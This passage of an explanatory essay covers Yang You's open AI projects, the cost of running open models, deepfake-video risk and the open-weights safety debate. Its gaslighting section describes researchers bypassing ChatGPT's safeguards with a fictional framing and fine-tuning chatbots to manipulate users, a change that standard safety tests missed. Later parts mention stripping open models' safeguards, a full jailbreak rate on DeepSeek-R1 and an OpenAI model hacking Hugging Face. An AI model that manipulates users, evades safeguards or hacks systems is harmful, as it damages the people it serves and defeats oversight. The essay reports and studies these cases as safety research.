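The last figure doesn't include the machines, and most buyers are large companies. SiliconFlow aims its shared service at developers and small and medium-sized firms, and it offers some models with fewer than 9 billion weights for free. At $3 a year, cost is no barrier to using an open model. But a customer who pays by the token sends data to someone else's servers, as with a closed model, which the ColossalChat announcement had warned about.

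Sacra's *Quality per Dollar Squeezes MiniMax* lists MiniMax M2.5, a language model, at $0.15 per million input tokens and $1.20 per million output tokens, well below R1's launch prices. But in mid-2026, DeepSeek told developers that it would double its API prices at peak hours from mid-July, according to China AI Dispatch.

Running the largest open models privately is much harder. DeepSeek V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion weights, which take up 800 GB at four bits each, not counting working memory. A server with eight of NVIDIA's B200 chips has about 1,440 GB, so the model fits. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro 1.6T · 每美元性能* puts a B200 at $1.95 an hour for a large cloud company. At that rate, the server costs about $2,600 a week or $137,000 a year. A university would probably pay more. Many laboratories could still afford a week's experiment, but a permanent private service would need a large grant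 or a sizeable firm's budget.

A small group would also get far fewer tokens from the server. On B200 chips, V4 Pro costs $0.20 per million tokens when each user receives 50 tokens per second, but that price depends on many people sharing the server. A researcher using it alone, at 138 tokens per second around the clock, would pay about $31 per million.

Better software can still lower these costs quickly, as You argues. Shan, Quilici and Chen (2026) report in *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time* that V4's inference performance improved 100-fold within 26 days. A small laboratory that waits a few weeks may therefore need far less computing power for the same work.

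Access to frontier models still depends on developers releasing them. SiliconFlow warns investors that developers may stop publishing their best models or start charging for them, especially when those models are ahead of the competition. Universities and small firms face the same risk. If that happened, they could keep using the weights they had already downloaded, but few could afford to train a successor.

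## What does open replication mean for safety and proliferation?

Yang You does not appear to have published a detailed statement, in English or Chinese, on misuse, loss of control, regulation or limits on what developers should release. He may have discussed these subjects in an interview or a post, and the lack of a prominent statement doesn't show what he thinks. The contents of his teams' releases and his university laboratory's research are better documented.

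### Warnings and safeguards in the releases

The ColossalChat announcement ends with a disclaimer that limits the model to academic research. The ban on commercial use came from Meta's and OpenAI's terms, so it had little to do with preventing harm. But in the version that Synced reprinted, the team also warned of "hallucination, toxicity, and bias", which it described as common faults of large language models. The team reported no measurements of these faults and had no practical way to stop people who had downloaded the files from ignoring the disclaimer.

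In the same announcement, the team credited RLHF with making a model's output more consistent with human values. Publishing the code could therefore help safety by letting outsiders train a model to behave well. But a group that ranked abusive answers highest could use the same code to train an abusive chatbot.

Open-Sora came with fewer precautions. For version 1.2, Zheng and colleagues filtered out clips that were unattractive, had little motion or contained too much on-screen text. For *Open-Sora 2.0*, the team added checks for blur and camera shake. These filters all concern picture quality. Neither paper describes a filter for sexual or violent footage, a block on harmful prompts or a label for artificial video. The impact statement in the 2.0 paper mentions potential consequences for society, "none of which we feel must be specifically highlighted here". This closely follows a stock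 sentence that the machine-learning conference ICML offers authors, so it is weak evidence of what the team believes.

In June 2024, Zheng and colleagues added watermark support to the project's web demo, but did not state its purpose in the note attached to the change. People who run the code themselves can leave the watermark out. The project's README still had no safety notice in April 2026. HPC-AI Technology offers the weights on its *Open-Sora-v2* download page under the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows anyone to modify the model and use it commercially.

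### The gaslighting experiment

You's laboratory has studied one safety problem directly. *Can a Large Language Model be a Gaslighter?* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), with You as last author, tested whether chatbots can manipulate people into doubting themselves. In one of its examples, a user who loves travelling tells a chatbot about a failed maths test, and the chatbot suggests that the passion for travel was a distraction.

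The team first needed examples of gaslighting, which ChatGPT's safeguards prevented it from writing on request. The researchers avoided the safeguards by asking for a story in which characters plan how to make a particular person think badly of himself. They then had ChatGPT play a psychologist who follows the plans, which produced 2,000 conversations. ChatGPT also wrote supportive replies to replace the manipulative ones for a safe version of the data.

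Li and colleagues fine-tuned three open models with 7 billion weights each (Llama 2, Vicuna and Mistral) on 1,752 of the conversations. They then tested each model by having it write the next reply in other conversations where the assistant had already begun gaslighting the user. GPT-4 scored the replies on eight criteria, including how supportive they were and how likely they were to cause self-blame or anxiety.

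The models' resistance to gaslighting fell by 29% on average. Training on the safe replies raised resistance by 12% on average across three methods. The best method, which also taught the models to prefer safe replies to manipulative ones, raised it by 10% for Llama 2 and 26% for Vicuna.

Two standard tests mostly missed the damage. On the first, a set of 200 dangerous questions, Llama 2 still refused nearly all of them after the gaslighting training, and Mistral answered fewer than before. On the second, which measures general helpfulness, one of the gaslighting versions of Vicuna scored 1% higher than the original. Someone who downloads an altered model could run both tests and find nothing wrong.

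The researchers compared GPT-4's scores with those of two people on 248 replies and found fairly close agreement, with correlations between 0.61 and 0.81. But the training and test conversations came from the same process, and the team did not measure the effect on real users. The experiment shows that the models' replies changed, but not how much harm those replies would do.

Access to the weights let the researchers train a defence, but an attacker could use the same weights to do the opposite. Closed access didn't prevent the problem either, since ChatGPT generated the harmful training data. Li and colleagues published that data and asked users to handle it cautiously and avoid "unwarranted dissemination", but that request is as hard to enforce as ColossalChat's disclaimer.

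### Realistic fake video

The main risk specific to Open-Sora is realistic fake video. OpenAI's *Sora System Card* lists misuse of people's likenesses and misleading or explicit video as possible risks of the original Sora. A company that runs a closed video service can refuse a prompt, inspect the result or close an account, but nobody can do this when someone runs Open-Sora privately.

Miao, Zhu and colleagues (2024) built *T2VSafetyBench*, a test of video models with 4,400 harmful prompts, more than half of them from real users. The prompts cover 12 kinds of risk, including one specific to video, in which each frame may look harmless but the sequence does not. The team used Open-Sora as a substitute for Sora, which was closed.

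No model was the safest in every category. Weaker models sometimes looked safe only because they couldn't depict what the prompt described, so Miao and colleagues expected the risks to grow as models improved. *SafeSora* (2024) reports a similar pattern in four open-source models given 300 harmful prompts. Most of the harmless videos were harmless because the model had failed to follow instructions. Open-Sora 2.0 follows prompts better than the 2024 versions, so it has probably lost some of this accidental protection.

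Making a clip is also cheap. Zheng and colleagues report that generating a 768-by-768-pixel video takes 1,656 seconds on one high-end chip. At $2 an hour, that costs about 92 cents. A small 256-pixel video takes a minute and costs about 3 cents. The model can also start from a still image, such as a photograph of a real person.

Open-Sora's five-second limit on clips offers little protection. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026), a study of AI "nudification" (making fake nude images of real people) on the message board 4chan, found that the videos it collected were mostly around five to eight seconds long. This shows that abusers use clips of about that length, but it isn't evidence that anyone used Open-Sora to make them.

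Open-Sora's weights probably add little to the danger now, because other companies have since released better open video models. The weights would have mattered more in March 2025, when Open-Sora 2.0 came out.

### Outside scrutiny and concentrated power

The wider debate about open weights extends well beyond You's projects, and its arguments come from other people. One argument for openness is that researchers can study a model without its developer's permission. Miao and colleagues could test Open-Sora but not Sora, and Li and colleagues could retrain Llama 2 without asking Meta. The company behind a closed model decides who may test it and can change the model halfway through a study.

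Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, makes a modest version of this argument. Tang sees open source as a chance for more people to work on safety together, provided they disclose flaws responsibly and test models jointly, but doesn't think open source is inherently safer.

Finding a flaw is less useful if the developer can't fix every copy. The operator of a closed service can repair the model for all users at once, but the developer of an open model can only publish a better version, which an attacker has no reason to adopt. Results from testing a replica also may not apply to the original. For example, tests of Open-Sora could not show how well OpenAI's own filters for Sora worked.

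In *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, Artzi (2026) writes that a variety of models could reduce the concentration of power, and that open models can more easily run on people's own devices, which helps protect privacy. Artzi is a Cornell professor who also works for Google DeepMind and whose research depends on open models.

Artzi also raises funding as a serious difficulty for this argument. Programmers can donate their time to open-source software, but someone has to pay for the chips and electricity that training requires. If Chinese developers depend on state support, some of the power passes to the state. If they train their models on the answers of closed models, as critics allege, they also depend on the companies that paid for the closed models. ColossalChat was a small example, since it used data from OpenAI's API.

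The argument about power still has some force, because a company that has released a model's weights can't switch off the copies that people already hold.

### Weights that nobody can recall

Critics object to this permanence because no one can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded, whereas a developer can restrict a closed model that turns out to help criminals. Artzi accepts that the safeguards on closed models are imperfect, but compares releasing a model openly to leaving a pistol on the table, and keeping it closed to locking the pistol in a cabinet. A closed model also has an owner to hold responsible. In 2026, an OpenAI model hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts open models. Hugging Face could turn to OpenAI, though the incident also shows that closed models can do harm.

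People who hold the weights can also remove a model's safeguards. *Open-Source AI Undermines Traditional AI Safety Approach*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that a few dozen training examples can be enough. It adds that careless developers could accidentally make a model harder to control. The gaslighting experiment supports the general point, although it used far more examples.

The post also cites a 100% success rate for attempts to bypass DeepSeek-R1's safeguards on HarmBench, a test made up of harmful requests. This is weaker evidence against open weights, because such attempts normally work through the prompt. A closed model with equally poor safety training would have failed too, although its owner could still block the method once it became known.

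The Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the binary* proposes a compromise in which developers would release more capable models once they had shown them to be safe enough, and restrict access when there was a credible threat of misuse. Under such a system, developers would need to run a test like that of Miao and colleagues on a video model before releasing it. Deciding how much evidence is enough is hard because developers can't undo a mistaken release as they can a mistaken delay.

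### Weights and recipes

The Open-Sora releases included both weights and a training recipe: the code, the settings and the order of the stages. With the weights, people can use the model's abilities at once and pay only to run it. Using the recipe is slower and more expensive, but it lets people build a different model with their own data and no safeguards to remove. A good recipe also stays useful longer, because people can apply it to the next base model, while weights become outdated as better models appear.

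Cheap recipes also weaken rules based on training compute, the total number of calculations in a training run. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than $10^{25}$ operations. A rough figure for Open-Sora 2.0 follows from its 4,160 chip-days, the H200's peak speed of about 989 trillion operations per second and the roughly 37% of that speed that the team achieved:

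$$4{,}160 \times 86{,}400 \times 989 \times 10^{12} \times 0.37 \approx 1.3 \times 10^{23}$$

This is about one seventy-fifth of the threshold, not counting the computing that went into Flux. A regulator who watched only for very large training runs would miss this one. Compute rules can still cover the most expensive models. But as recipes improve, developers need less computing to reach the same ability, so a fixed threshold misses more capable models each year.

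It is uncertain how much any one recipe contributes to proliferation. The Open-Sora team took many of its methods from published papers, so a well-funded group could have assembled something similar. The recipe also comes without the training data, as the European Open Source AI Index notes. The published costs help regulators as well as imitators by showing what a given budget can buy.

### The lag between closed and open models

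The protection closed models offer depends partly on how soon open ones catch up. In 2025, Shanghai Jiao Tong University described the best open models as rapidly approaching closed ones in performance. In July 2026, Artzi wrote that Chinese open models seemed to have taken a major step towards closing the gap, but added that the size of the remaining gap was still unclear and that public benchmarks had become a very poor measure of what models can do.

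Critics of openness can treat the lag between closed and open models as time to prepare. If a closed model learns to find a new kind of software flaw, defenders can repair their systems before anyone can download a model with the same skill. Faster open releases would shorten that time. Supporters can answer that if open models soon catch up anyway, the delay brings little benefit compared with the loss of independent research and private use.

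The value of a delay also depends on the kind of harm. *Open-Source AI Undermines Traditional AI Safety Approach* lists hacking, online fraud and the creation of biological weapons as possible misuses of open models, but describes them as growing future risks rather than attacks that have already happened.

*From Celebrities to Anyone* describes fake videos that have already been used for abuse. A lag helps less against such videos than against hacking, because the people shown in them have no system to repair in the meantime.

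### Positions in Singapore and China

Singapore, where You works, has no clear public position on open weights comparable to the arguments from China. The Cognitive Revolution's *Chinese AI*, an interview with Brian Tse of Beijing-based Concordia AI, covers Singapore's role as a bridge in international cooperation on AI. That diplomatic role doesn't commit the country to either side.

China has encouraged open models, partly for national reasons. Just Security's *Open Questions for China's Open-Source AI Regulation* reports that Zhou Hongyi, head of the Chinese technology company 360 Group, credited DeepSeek's openness with helping China move from follower to leader in AI. Yang You similarly wants Chinese AI to reach the world.

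Chinese supporters also defend openness on safety grounds. According to The Next Web's *Zhipu’s founder says frontier AI should stay open to everyone*, Tang Jie, the founder of the AI company Zhipu, wrote in an internal memo that real safety comes from broad participation, sharing and oversight, not from technological barriers. Zhipu releases open models, so it has a stake in the debate. Shanghai Jiao Tong University is more cautious, acknowledging that disputes over the risks have grown and calling for "responsible" open-source AI.

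China's rules also require developers to test AI systems before deployment and to label AI-generated content, both subjects of the interview with Tse. Labels are relevant to fake video, but officials can check a public service much more easily than a private copy of Open-Sora.

The debate in China became more pressing in July 2026, when Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. *Beyond Kimi K3* (2026), a podcast from CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University, calls it the largest open-weight model to date and discusses how far such models are a global public good. The Next Web reports that Beijing is considering curbs on the country's best open models. Kimi K3 and DeepSeek's models are Chinese, so such curbs could widen the gap between open and closed models far more than any decision by You's teams.
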